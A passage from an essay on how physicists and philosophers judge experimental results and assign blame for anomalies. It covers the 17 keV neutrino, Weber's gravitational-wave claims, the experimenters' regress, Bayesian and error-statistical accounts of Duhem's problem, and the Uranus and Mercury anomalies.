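Simpson studied beta decay, in which an electron and a neutrino share a fixed amount of energy. If the neutrino has almost no mass, the electron can carry off nearly all the energy. If the neutrino has a mass of 17 keV (kiloelectronvolts, a unit physicists use for both energy and mass), about a thirtieth of the electron's mass, the electron's maximum energy is 17 keV lower. Simpson proposed that beta decay produces such a neutrino in a small fraction p of cases and a practically massless one in the rest. A graph of the electrons' energies would then be the sum of two curves, one ending 17 keV below the other, with a kink where the lower one ends.

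The kink is small. Jaros (1992), in *Searches for Massive Neutrinos in Nuclear Beta Decay*, gives a formula for its shape. At a distance x below the maximum energy, with x greater than 17 keV, the number of electrons divided by the number expected without heavy neutrinos is approximately

1 + p × √(1 − 17²/x²)

If p is 1 percent, there are 0.5 percent too many electrons at 20 keV below the maximum and 0.9 percent too many at 34 keV below. Counting enough electrons to detect these excesses is feasible, because a count of a million in each 1 keV interval has chance fluctuations of about 0.1 percent. It is harder to build an apparatus that does not itself distort the curve by half a percent.

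Simpson had put tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, inside a silicon crystal that served as the detector. The electrons' maximum energy was 18.6 keV and the kink was at 1.5 keV, which gave the neutrino a mass of 17.1 keV. According to the magazine Analog, he worked hard to rule out faults in the electronics, cosmic rays, background radioactivity and incomplete absorption of energy in the crystal. He first put p at about 3 percent and later revised it to 1.1 percent.

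Early attempts to repeat the result failed, but then support arrived. Physics Today's *Four of five new experiments claim evidence for 17 keV neutrinos* (1991) appeared when belief in the particle was near its height. Some of the main results were these, with the statistical and other uncertainties combined where the experimenters gave both:

| Experiment | Source of electrons | Detector | p, in percent |
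|---|---|---|---|
| Guelph, 1989 | Tritium | Germanium crystal | 1.11 ± 0.14 |
| Guelph, 1989 | Sulphur-35 | Silicon crystal | 0.73 ± 0.14 |
| Oxford, 1991 | Sulphur-35 | Silicon crystal | 0.84 ± 0.08 |
| Berkeley, 1991 | Carbon-14 | Germanium crystal | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Caltech, 1992 | Sulphur-35 | Magnetic spectrometer | below 0.27 |
| Tokyo, 1992 | Nickel-63 | Magnetic spectrometer | below 0.10 |
| Argonne, 1993 | Sulphur-35 | Silicon crystal with magnetic guide | −0.04 ± 0.11 |

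The positive results looked impressive. The kink came at about 1.5 keV for tritium, 150 keV for sulphur and 140 keV for carbon, but always about 17 keV below the maximum energy, as it should if a new particle caused it. Andrew Hime and Nick Jelley reported in *New Evidence for the 17 keV Neutrino* (1991) that the data from their Oxford experiment departed from the ordinary curve by eight standard deviations.

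But all the positive results came from crystal detectors. Magnetic spectrometers, which sort electrons by how far a magnetic field bends their paths, never showed the kink. Sceptics suspected the crystals, but Simpson suspected the spectrometers, because the physicists who used them had to adjust the expected curve to fit their data, and such adjustments could hide a kink. His concern was reasonable, since according to *Constraints on the Active and Sterile Neutrino Masses from Beta-Ray Spectra* (2015), one group used a correction of 4.5 percent at the relevant energy, several times the size of the effect it was looking for.

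A group from Argonne, Berkeley and elsewhere, led by Stuart Freedman, resolved the disagreement. It used the same kind of source and detector as Oxford, but a superconducting magnet guided the electrons to the crystal, so the experiment did not need the metal plates, or baffles, that had kept stray electrons away from the Oxford detector. The data fitted the ordinary curve without adjustment. The Oxford and Argonne values for p differ by more than six times their combined uncertainty, so at least one experiment contained an error that its stated uncertainty did not cover.

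A null result can mean that there is nothing to find or that the apparatus could not have found it. Freedman's group tested the second possibility by adding carbon-14 to its sulphur-35 source and running the experiment again. Electrons from carbon-14 have a maximum energy of 156.5 keV and those from sulphur-35 a maximum of 167.2 keV, so a trace of carbon bends the sulphur curve about 11 keV below its maximum, much as a heavy neutrino would bend it 17 keV below. The added carbon accounted for 1.34 percent of the decays, a figure the group had measured separately. The physicists then calculated how badly each explanation fitted the data, on a scale where chance alone gives a misfit of about 1. Sulphur alone gave 3.5, and sulphur with carbon gave 1.06. The fit also put the share of carbon at 1.4 ± 0.1 percent, so the apparatus could detect a distortion of this size and measure it correctly.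 *Evidence against a 17 keV neutrino from 35S beta decay* presented this test together with the null result.

The test measured how often a method reports nothing when the thing is there (the miss rate, m). It did not explain the positive results, which raised the question of how often a method reports something when nothing is there (the false-alarm rate, f).

Physics Today's *In Old and New Experiments, the 17-keV Neutrino Goes Away* (1993) describes how the explanations emerged. In January 1992 Leo Piilonen had reported a computer simulation suggesting that electrons bouncing off the baffles might have caused the Oxford signal. Hime paid little attention until the Argonne result shocked him. He then measured the scattering with sources that emit electrons of a single energy. Only about 1 percent of the electrons bounced off the baffles, but almost all of these lost less than 20 keV, which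 put them in the energy range where they could distort the result most. Once Hime included them in his analysis, the Oxford data fitted just as well without a heavy neutrino as with one. At Berkeley the signal came from electrical interference between the detector and a surrounding ring meant to identify unusable events. When Eric Norman's group disconnected the ring, the signal disappeared.

Some details remained unsettled. Simpson's original tritium results were still unexplained in 1993, and the 2015 review attributes most of the false signal in sulphur to energy that electrons lost inside the source, not to the baffles. But the main experiments in favour had failed, and the Tokyo experiment had recorded 2.4 billion electrons and found no kink anywhere. None of the decisive checks assumed that heavy neutrinos don't exist, so physicists who had doubted Simpson from the start could use them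 without circular reasoning.

It is odd, as Simpson said at the time, that different faults in different laboratories produced evidence for nearly the same nonexistent particle. This may have happened because everyone knew what number to expect. Experimenters who get a surprising answer keep looking for mistakes, while those who get the expected one may stop, as Einstein and de Haas did when their measurement matched their theory. If so, the experiments were less independent than their different equipment made them seem. Blind analysis would have removed this influence, but it would not have revealed the problem with the baffles.

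### Weber's gravitational waves

General relativity predicts that violent events such as exploding stars send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the late 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with large aluminium bars. Heat alone keeps a bar vibrating, so Weber compared two bars far apart and counted the moments when both vibrated strongly at once. To find out how many coincidences would occur by chance, he shifted one record in time relative to the other and counted again. He found more coincidences without the shift than with it, and concluded that gravitational waves were shaking both bars.

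Weber's claim conflicted with theory, because he reported detecting waves about a thousand times as often as calculations from general relativity suggested. Lindley's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* says the sky would have had to be teeming with nearby events on the scale of a supernova. But other physicists did not dismiss him on these grounds, and several groups built their own detectors. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported that Richard Garwin and James Levine at IBM had found nothing in 18 days of data, and that Anthony Tyson at Bell Labs had found nothing in three months. In the end, six experiments failed to confirm Weber's result.

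The critics tested their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars, and the pulses showed up in their data. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, reports that similar pulses did not show up when either Weber or the critics used Weber's method of analysis. Weber admitted that the critics' method was better for short pulses, but he argued that gravitational waves must then come in longer ones, for which his method was more sensitive. The critics applied his method to their data and still found nothing. Ronald Drever, who had built a detector in Britain, looked for longer pulses and also found none.

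Weber had also suggested that a weak gravitational wave might produce a strong vibration by releasing energy stored in his bars. Drever's group tested this in two ways. For two months it sent pulses into its own bar that were too weak to detect, and none became detectable. It also sent bursts of five equal, stronger pulses. If the first pulse had released stored energy, the later ones should have produced smaller vibrations, but all five vibrations looked the same.

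Weber's own data had other problems. In a letter in the December 1974 Physics Today, Garwin described a mistake that David Douglass had found in Weber's computer program, which sometimes recorded two events as simultaneous when they were not. This mistake alone had created nearly all the supposedly real coincidences on a tape covering four days in June 1973. Garwin and Levine also showed by simulation that an analyst could produce a signal from pure noise by choosing, after seeing the data, how strong a vibration had to be to count.

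Weber's most revealing mistake concerned the clocks. He reported an excess of coincidences between two detectors, but the two sets of data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. No wave could have caused those coincidences, so Weber had unintentionally shown that his method could lead him to find a signal in data that could not contain one.

Weber defended himself in 1976 and 1977. He showed that his excess persisted over a range of thresholds for counting a vibration, and explained that he had withdrawn from processing the data in 1972 and that his group occasionally added false signals to check that the analysis would find them. These precautions were sensible, but hardly anyone noticed them. Franklin doubts that other physicists could have checked the claim about thresholds unless Weber had let one of them reanalyse his data. The design of the IBM detector included such precautions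 from the start. Levine and Garwin (1975), in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, list calibration with mechanical pulses, a full simulation of the apparatus and "hands-off" computer analysis among their design criteria.

Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, with the LIGO observatories. Those waves were far too weak for Weber's bars to register.

### The experimenters' regress

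The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists on both sides of the dispute and came to a different view of how it ended. In *Changing Order* (1985) he argued that physicists faced a circular problem. To find out whether gravitational waves of a certain strength are reaching the Earth, they need a good detector. But a good detector is one that gives the right answer, and they don't know the right answer until they have used a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress.

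Calibration breaks the circle when the instrument is of a familiar kind. A physicist who doubts a spectrometer can test it on hydrogen, whose spectrum is known. Weber's critics had no gravitational wave of known strength, so they used an artificial pulse in the bar instead. Collins objected that this assumes the bar responds to a pulse as it would to a wave, which was part of what Weber disputed. On his Cardiff University page, Collins suggests that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting calibration by electrostatic pulses. He could even have rejected tests with rotating weights near the bar, since these act through ordinary gravitational pull and not through waves. Collins also argued that the six negative experiments were not true copies of Weber's, so any difference in design might explain why they found nothing. In his view, logic and evidence could not settle the matter, and the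 community settled it by negotiation, influenced by careers, interests and hopes for future work.

In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, Franklin (1999) takes up this challenge. He accepts that the physicists followed no formal rule, such as one by which four mistakes discredit an experiment and three do not. But he thinks they made a reasoned judgement, based on the pulses, the exchange of data and programs between the critics, the trials of Weber's own method and the errors in his analysis.

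Franklin's argument is stronger, because much of the evidence against Weber did not depend on the calibration pulses. Even someone who rejects them has to accept that a programming mistake created the coincidences of June 1973, and that Weber's method found a signal in records made four hours apart. These facts remove most of the reason to believe his claim, but they don't show that the waves were absent. To show that, physicists needed to know that their own detectors would have registered the waves, and for this they relied on the pulses. Collins is right that using the pulses as a substitute for the waves involves an assumption, but both sides had good physical reasons to accept it.

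Collins's worry is more serious where experimenters adjust an apparatus until it gives acceptable results. Giacomo Morpurgo looked for free quarks, particles whose electric charge would be one or two thirds of the electron's. At first his apparatus gave charges of every size. He moved two metal plates further apart, began to get only whole multiples of the electron's charge, and reported that he had found no free quarks. The sociologist and historian Andrew Pickering concluded that Morpurgo stopped adjusting when his results agreed with a theory he was willing to accept. Franklin replied that experiments since Robert Millikan's had found whole charges, so an apparatus that could not reproduce them was faulty. This justifies the adjustment, but reproducing whole charges doesn't show that the apparatus would also have registered a fractional one. Morpurgo could not test it with a known fractional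 charge, because nobody had one.

Philosophers still disagree about how far calibration can stop the regress. Eran Tal describes calibration as modeling several measuring processes and checking that they agree. Nora Boyd objects that this defeats the purpose of calibration, which was to judge an instrument by something other than success at its main task. If the standard is only another measurement that agrees with the first, the regress returns. Hasok Chang answers that standards improve over time, as scientists use each generation of instruments to build and correct the next. Slobodan Perović found that physicists at the Large Hadron Collider first tested the detectors on well-known particles, as Franklin describes, but kept calibrating during the experiment until calibration and measurement became hard to separate.

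The two cases suggest that the problem is smaller when the substitute signal closely resembles the real one. A trace of carbon-14 bends an electron spectrum in almost the same way as a heavy neutrino, and Freedman's group knew from a separate measurement how much it had added. An artificial pulse was a less certain substitute for a gravitational wave, which nobody had yet detected.

### Why the strategies work

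In *It Probably is a Valid Experimental Result* (1988), Franklin and Colin Howson argued that Franklin's strategies have a common justification, because success with any of them raises the probability that the result is valid. By Bayes's theorem, passing a check supports a result's validity only if a valid result is more likely to pass than an invalid one. The same reasoning applies to instruments. Suppose a physicist thinks a new spectrometer has an even chance of working, and that a working one would show the hydrogen lines correctly 95 percent of the time and a faulty one 10 percent of the time. If the spectrometer shows them correctly, the probability that it works rises from 0.50 to 0.90. If the calibration missed most faults, so that 90 percent of faulty spectrometers also passed, the probability would rise only to 0.51.

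The argument also explains why Freedman's planted carbon was valuable. Suppose someone gives the heavy neutrino an even chance of existing, and then an apparatus that almost never raises false alarms finds nothing. The null result multiplies the odds that the neutrino exists by roughly m, the apparatus's miss rate. If the apparatus could easily miss a kink, so that m is 0.5, the probability of the neutrino falls to 0.33. If the test with the planted distortion has shown that m is only 0.02, the probability falls to 0.02.

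The calculation shows a limit to the strategy of ruling out other errors. Suppose a physicist gives V a probability of 0.4, each of four known faults 0.1, and faults that nobody has thought of 0.2. Excluding the four known faults raises the probability of V to 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, but it also raises the probability of the unknown faults from 0.2 to 0.33. Simpson became convinced after excluding every fault he could think of, but elimination could not make his result more certain than the completeness of his list.

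Independent confirmation is strong evidence because separate instruments rarely fail in the same way. If each of two experiments finds a real effect 90 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time, two positive results multiply the odds of the effect by 9 × 9 = 81. But if half of each experiment's false alarms come from a shared cause, both will raise a false alarm together about 5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, and the factor falls from 81 to about 15. Four positive experiments on the 17-keV neutrino looked so convincing because people, in effect, multiplied the factors as if the experiments were independent.

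Franklin and Howson's argument uses "valid" differently from how Franklin uses it elsewhere. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, a valid result is one that experimenters have argued for in the correct way, using strategies like these. A result can be valid in that sense and still be wrong, and passing more checks makes it more valid by definition. The probability argument is informative only if V means that the result is correct.

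The argument also requires numbers that physicists can't always measure. Freedman's group measured m, but physicists often have to guess how many faulty instruments would pass a test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo thought this approach was backward-looking. In *New Experimentalism and the Bayesian Way* (1996), she asked for "forward-looking tools for arriving at reliable data", which she wanted to build from the statistical methods that experimenters already use to separate real effects from artefacts.

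## Do prior beliefs or rival theories decide where the blame falls?

Dorling's astronomer blames A, the assumption about the Earth's rotation, because of the probabilities Dorling gave him. Deborah Mayo thinks the calculation therefore solves nothing. She compares it to a homework problem in which the student already knows which assumption scientists blamed and has to find starting probabilities that make Bayes's theorem give the same answer. If all of Dorling's numbers for T and A were swapped, the probability of T would fall to 0.003 and that of A would stay at 0.897, so the astronomer would blame T instead.

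Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, finds the same flexibility in an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each of three objects either has a certain property or lacks it, giving eight possible combinations. If all eight are equally probable, learning that the first two objects have the property leaves the probability for the third at one half. Carnap wanted the earlier observations to affect this probability, so he gave higher starting probabilities to combinations in which the objects are alike. Probability theory allows either choice. Norton concludes that the interesting assumptions often come from outside the theory, which only ensures that we combine them consistently.

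However, Mayo's reversal requires more than changing the prior probabilities of T and A. When Dorling swapped only those, nearly all the blame still fell on A. To shift it to T, we must also assume that rivals to T readily explain the anomaly and that a failure of A hardly ever would. These are claims about what certain theories and disturbances would produce, and physicists can examine them.

### Severe tests

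Mayo's own account starts from how well a test can detect mistakes. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that fit it less well if it were false. Suppose researchers find more lung cancer among people exposed to a chemical than among others, and chance alone would produce an excess this large only 1 percent of the time. The claim that the excess is not due to chance has then passed a severe test.

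Now suppose they find no excess. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, imagines a researcher who still thinks the chemical causes lung cancer and suggests that the exposed people took more vitamins, which cancelled the harm. This fits the data, but a researcher who looks for a compensating difference between two groups will often find one even if the chemical is harmless. A researcher who searches through other diseases for an excess will often find one too. With 50 unrelated diseases and a 1 percent chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39 percent.

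For a failed prediction, this means that E counts against T only if a severe test has ruled out an error in A. To blame A, scientists need positive evidence that A is false and that this caused the anomaly. If they have neither the severe test nor the evidence against A, they don't yet know which is at fault, and Mayo thinks they should say so.

Mayo and Dorling agree that the Moon's anomaly did not discredit Newton's theory, but they disagree about A. Dorling's astronomer becomes 99.7 percent sure that something is altering the Earth's rotation, although he has no new evidence about the Earth apart from the anomaly. Mayo thinks he was entitled only to withhold blame from Newton's theory until someone tested A.

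She also objects that Dorling's procedure makes it too easy to blame A when A is true. With Dorling's numbers, the astronomer blames A every time E occurs, including the 6 cases in 2,006 in which A is true. If such cases are that rare, he will seldom be wrong. But if gravity obeys some unknown law that speeds up the Moon, he is wrong, and he can't discover this by following the procedure.

### Newton's defenders after the eclipse

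Mayo's main example is the dispute after the 1919 eclipse. On Newton's theory, the Sun should bend starlight by at most half as much as Einstein predicted. Once astronomers accepted that the larger bending was real, Newton's defenders looked for something other than gravity that could have caused it. One of them was the physicist Oliver Lodge, who believed he could communicate with his dead son through the ether and needed Newton's physics to keep the ether. Mayo argues that Lodge could have met all of Dorling's conditions, and that he would then have been justified, on the Bayesian calculation, in being nearly certain that some other factor was responsible.

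No one argued that way; for about three years, physicists proposed particular factors and tested them. Alexander Anderson suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. His critics replied that this required a much larger drop in temperature than observers had recorded, and that the effect would have been too small in any case. Other proposals failed similarly, because the factor was either too weak to bend the light enough or, if made stronger, implied something false.

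Einstein's supporters had to meet the same standard when they blamed a heated mirror for the photographs from Sobral that agreed with Newton. The observers developed four of the plates the day after the eclipse and found that the focus had changed seriously. Astronomers had to know the change of focus very precisely to calculate the bending of starlight, and for these plates they did not. Mayo points out that Newton's defenders had every reason to defend the photographs as evidence but found no good argument for them.

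The example is less damaging to Dorling than Mayo suggests. Dorling required that no plausible rival explain the anomaly, and Einstein had predicted this one. Set r, the rivals' share, at 1, the prior for Newton's theory at 0.9, and the prior for A, the absence of other factors, at 0.6. The probability of Newton's theory then falls to 0.78. If tests of the proposed factors raise the prior for A to 0.99, it falls to 0.08. The calculation responds to the physicists' tests in the right direction, though nearly all of the fall comes from the tests.

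### How much a severe test needs to rule out

The philosopher Larry Laudan doubted that anyone could calculate how severe a test is, because that requires the probability that a claim would pass if it were false, and a claim can be false in indefinitely many ways. Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, answers that scientists can ask narrower questions. For example, the claim that a distorted mirror accounts for at least a tenth of an effect is false only if the mirror accounts for less than a tenth. Mayo accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor, but notes that a doctor can test for a throat infection without listing every other cause of a sore throat.

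*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion from Karl Popper's philosophy, in which a theory is corroborated by surviving attempts to refute it. Auxiliary assumptions can be corroborated in the same way, so a follower of Popper can also compare how well tested T and A are without assigning either a prior probability.

Mayo's rule of asking one question at a time works well for errors that someone has thought of. But like Franklin's strategy of ruling out known errors, it can't show that the list of possible errors is complete.

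Mayo also goes too far when she writes that there is no reason for the assessment of A to depend on one's opinion of T. Physicists who calibrate a spectrometer on hydrogen rely on that dependence, because they blame the instrument if the lines come out wrong. Mayo could reply that the evidence about hydrogen matters, rather than how strongly a physicist believes the theory. But then evidence for T can count against A, as it does in Dorling's calculation.

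### Howson's reply

Howson (1997), in *A Logic of Induction*, divides the complaint about priors into two. In historical work, priors are meant to describe what people at the time believed, so a historian can't choose them freely. The complaint does apply to Bayesian theory as a standard of reasoning, which puts no limits on priors, but Howson considers this no defect because deductive logic doesn't determine anyone's premises either. He accepts that someone could consistently doubt that a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, despite overwhelming evidence, and that Bayesian theory could not prove this person irrational.

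Some Bayesians add that people with different priors will eventually agree if they see enough evidence. Howson warns against relying on this, because the theorems describe what happens in the limit and don't guarantee agreement by any given date. This means they don't help with a first anomaly.

He then attacks Mayo's alternative with an example. Suppose that 999 people in 1,000 have a disease. A test never gives a positive result for a healthy person and misses only 5 percent of the sick. Out of 100,000 people, 100 are healthy and all of them test negative. Of the 99,900 who are sick, 4,995 also test negative. So 98 percent of the people who test negative have the disease, although the test's error rates are low. The chance that a sick person tests negative, which is 5 percent, is different from the chance that a person who tests negative is sick. Howson concludes that error rates alone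 are no guide to whether a claim is correct.

Mayo changes the example to an admissions test. Almost nobody in Mary's district is ready for college. Students who are ready always pass, and those who aren't pass 5 percent of the time. On Howson's reasoning, Mary is probably not ready even though she passes. He would have said so whatever her score, so she had no chance to show that she was ready by taking the test. If half the students in her district had been ready, the same score would have made it about 95 percent probable that she was. Mayo thinks the score should be judged by what it indicates about Mary, regardless of how many other students in her district are ready.

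Mayo is asking what the evidence indicates, while Howson is asking what to believe once everything is taken into account. Mary's pass raises the probability that she is ready from 0.1 percent to 2 percent, about a twentyfold increase. A Bayesian can call this strong evidence and still think she is probably not ready.

Mayo's criticism carries weight for a theory such as Newton's, because no one can look up the proportion of similar theories that are true, so the prior probability is a matter of judgement. For auxiliary assumptions, the prior can often be based on observed frequencies. A laboratory may know that one detector in ten develops a fault each year, and it would be foolish to ignore that rate when a detector gives a strange result.

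### Strevens's formula

Michael Strevens accepted the Bayesian approach but argued in 2001 that Dorling and his followers were calculating the wrong quantity. An anomaly shows that T and A are not both true, but it usually provides other evidence too. In the Einstein–de Haas experiment, for example, the rod turned by the wrong amount, but its turning at all supported T. The posterior probability of T mixes these two effects.

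Strevens thought Duhem's problem concerned only the effect of refuting the conjunction of T and A. He also argued that the standard solution begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution. The standard solution requires separate estimates of how probable E is under each remaining combination of T and A, and those estimates already largely determine how E bears on T and on A.

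He therefore asked how the probability of T should change if we learn only that T and A are not both true. Let p(A|T) be the probability that A is true if T is. The probability that both are true is p(A|T) × p(T), and the new information removes it, leaving 1 − p(A|T) × p(T). The part of this in which T is true is p(T) × (1 − p(A|T)), since A must then be false. Dividing the part by the whole gives the new probability of T:

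Q(T) = p(T) × (1 − p(A|T)) ÷ (1 − p(A|T) × p(T))

Swapping T and A gives the formula for Q(A). In the example of Prout's hypothesis, Howson and Urbach use priors of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A. If T and A are independent, Q(T) is 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.46, or 0.78, and Q(A) is 0.6 × 0.1 ÷ 0.46, or 0.13.

T loses 0.12 and A loses 0.47, four times as much. The initial doubts about them were 0.1 and 0.4, which are also in the ratio of one to four. This is no coincidence. Subtracting Q(T) from p(T) gives

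loss of T = p(T and A) × (1 − p(T)) ÷ (1 − p(T and A))

and the loss of A differs only in having 1 − p(A) in place of 1 − p(T). On Strevens's formula, then, T and A share the blame in proportion to how much we doubted each of them beforehand, and most of it always falls on whichever we believed less.

The table compares his results with the full posteriors. The last row shows Dorling's variation on the Moon case, with the priors swapped.

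| Case | Prior T | Prior A | Strevens, T | Strevens, A | Full posterior, T | Full posterior, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prout | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Moon | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Moon, priors exchanged | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.067 |

In the first two rows both methods blame A. In the last row they blame different things, although they start from the same beliefs.

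### Why the two methods disagree

Strevens's formula ignores whatever E shows beyond the refutation of the pair. To put this back, we multiply his odds by a ratio:

full posterior odds of T = Strevens's odds of T × (probability of E if T is true and A false ÷ probability of E if T is false)

His formula approximates the full posterior only if the two probabilities are nearly equal, so that their ratio is close to 1. A similar condition applies to A.

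Prout's case comes fairly close to meeting this condition for T. Howson and Urbach's probabilities for the chlorine result are 0.02 and 0.01, so the ratio is 2, which raises the probability of T from 0.78 to 0.88. In the last row of the table, E has a probability of 0.05 if T is true and A is false. If T is false, A has a 90 percent chance of being true. E then has a probability of 0.001 if A is true and 0.05 if A is false, which averages to 0.0059. The ratio for T is therefore about 8.5, which raises its odds from 0.15 to 1.27, a probability of 0.56. E has a probability of 0.001 if A is true and 0.05 if A is false, so the ratio for A is one fiftieth, which cuts its odds from 3.6 to 0.072, a probability of 0.067.

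Dorling's case does not meet the condition because r is only 1/50. When T and A are independent, Strevens's formula is the same as Dorling's with r set to 1. This assumes that the rivals explain the anomaly as well as a failure of A does. If they do, prior beliefs decide where the blame falls, but if r is small, the rivals' poor explanation of the anomaly can outweigh those beliefs.

### The exchange with Fitelson and Waterman

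Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens had relied on an idealization that is far stronger than it appears and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. A little algebra supports them. Refuting the pair leaves three combinations: T alone is true, A alone is true, or neither is. For Strevens's formula to give the full posterior of T, the probability of E when T alone is true must equal its average over all three. For the formula to be right about A as well, the probability of E when A alone is true must equal the same average. The third probability must then equal it too, so E is equally probable in all three cases and can't favour any of them.

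Real anomalies seldom meet that requirement. On Howson and Urbach's numbers, even the chlorine result is twice as probable when T alone is true as in either of the other two cases.

Strevens's defence is that he meant to isolate one part of E's effect, the part that comes from refuting T and A together. Whether the rest is small enough to neglect is a separate question, and the answer varies from case to case. This defence is consistent, but it limits the formula's use, because a scientist deciding whether to keep relying on T needs to consider all of E's effect, including the part the formula leaves out.

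In 2007, Fitelson and Waterman called Strevens's reply useful but thought it had not met their most important worries. They turned to comparative confirmation, which concerns whether E counts more heavily against T or against A. This is a fairer test, since a formula can get both probabilities somewhat wrong and still get this comparison right, as Strevens's does with Howson and Urbach's numbers for Prout.

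His formula can fail this test too. It leaves T more probable than A whenever T started out more probable, while Dorling's formula does so whenever o(T) is greater than r × o(A). If r is 1/50 and T has a prior of 0.6, or odds of 1.5, the two formulas disagree for any A with odds between 1.5 and 75, which means a prior between 0.6 and nearly 0.99. Most instruments that scientists trust would fall in that range.

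*The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two models and favors Dorling's. That seems right for deciding what to believe whenever there are grounds for estimating r. When there are none, Strevens's formula is more useful, because it shows how the blame would fall if all we learned from the anomaly was that T and A are not both true.

### When T and A stand or fall together

Dorling assumed that T and A are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. Mayo found this plausible for Newton's theory and the tides. Strevens did not need the assumption, because his formula contains p(A|T) instead of p(A). He thought that the assumption seldom holds. For example, if an instrument has supplied much of the evidence for a theory, a fault in the instrument weakens the theory.

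The effect can be large. Keep T at 0.6, A at 0.9 and Dorling's probabilities for E, but suppose that most of the evidence for T came from the instrument in question. A physicist might then give T a probability of 0.65 if the instrument works and only 0.12 if it doesn't, which still averages to 0.6. The four combinations have these weights:

| Combination | Prior probability | Chance of E | Cases of E in 1,000,000 |
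|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.588 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.012 | 0.05 | 600 |
| T false, A true | 0.312 | 0.001 | 312 |
| T false, A false | 0.088 | 0.05 | 4,400 |

T is true in 600 of the 5,312 cases, so its probability is 0.11, compared with 0.56 when T and A were independent. The probability of A is 0.06, about the same as in the independent case. The anomaly is still strong evidence against the instrument, but blaming the instrument no longer protects the theory, because T and A are both false in most of the remaining cases.

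With these numbers, Strevens's formula gives 0.03 for T and 0.76 for A. The two methods still give different results for A, but both now imply that T is probably false.

### Testing A and listing the rivals

Scientists can reduce these disagreements by testing A in a way that does not depend on T. In the earlier case, T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, the two are independent, and r is 1/50. Suppose someone tests the instrument on a known sample, and that a working instrument would pass 95 percent of the time and a faulty one 5 percent. The table shows what each formula gives after both the anomaly and the test.

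| Result of the test | Dorling, T | Dorling, A | Strevens, T | Strevens, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Instrument passes | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Instrument fails | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

If the instrument passes, both formulas make T more doubtful than A. Mayo would agree if the test could have exposed the faults that matter, because A would then have passed a severe test. If the instrument fails, both formulas make A more doubtful. The priors still affect the exact numbers, but they no longer determine which is more doubtful.

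Astronomers eventually found such a test for the Moon. They used the Earth's rotation as their clock, so if the rotation was irregular, other bodies should also seem to run fast or slow. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones, the Astronomer Royal, showed that the Sun and Mercury had departed from their predicted positions in step, each in proportion to its normal speed across the sky. A new law for the Moon alone would not explain the departures of the Sun and Mercury.

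When no independent test of A is available, the dispute depends on r. With T at 0.6 and A at 0.9, they end up equally probable when r is one sixth. Suppose T has ten equally credible rivals. If one of them predicts the anomaly, T ends at 0.44 and A at 0.26. If two do, T ends at 0.35 and A at 0.42. Overlooking a single rival can therefore change which of the two comes out more probable, so anyone who wants to excuse T should name its rivals and work out what each one predicts, instead of estimating r as a whole. They then have to guess only the share for theories that nobody has proposed yet.

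## Would the criteria have chosen correctly in cases since resolved?

When the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found in 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, nobody could have listed general relativity, which explains the orbit, as a rival, because Einstein did not complete it until 1915. A fair test of the criteria must therefore use only what people knew at the time, and it must include cases in which they chose wrongly.

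Four questions cover most of what the philosophers recommended. Did rival theories explain the anomaly? Had anyone calibrated the instrument? Did the proposed repair predict anything new? Could anyone test the suspect auxiliary assumption on its own? We can ask these questions about the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, a 2011 experiment in which neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, and the muon's magnetic moment.

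### Uranus and Mercury

Alexis Bouvard of the Paris Observatory calculated tables of the future positions of Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus. The tables for Jupiter and Saturn were very accurate, but Uranus soon strayed from its predicted positions. Here T is Newton's theory of gravity, and A is the assumption that no unknown body pulls on Uranus. Bouvard suspected that A was false. A few astronomers wondered whether gravity weakens differently at great distances, but nobody had a law that gave the observed positions, so r, the rivals' share, was small. The measurements were also hard to blame, since the same methods gave good results for Jupiter and Saturn.

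Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, the night his letter reached Berlin, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest compared the sky with a new star chart and found Neptune within 1 degree of the predicted place. Le Verrier had placed the planet at 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun instead of 30, but he had the direction right. Seventeen days later William Lassell saw a moon of Neptune, whose motion gives the planet's mass without reference to Uranus.

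Mercury's anomaly is much smaller. Its perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, advances about 38 seconds of arc per century more than the pull of the known planets explains (later astronomers raised the figure to 43). Le Verrier proposed that a planet or a group of asteroids lay between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers had timed Mercury's passages across the Sun's face precisely, no rival explained the anomaly, the repair predicted something nobody had seen, and observers could look for it. The answers to the four questions would have been the same for Uranus in the summer of 1846, so nobody could have used them to tell the two cases apart in 1859. The success with Neptune made the new repair look even better.

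Later that year an amateur reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, and Le Verrier named the supposed planet Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and claimed several sightings, but found no planet. However, they could look for a body so near the Sun only during a total eclipse or when it crossed the Sun's face, and they might have missed a cloud of small bodies.

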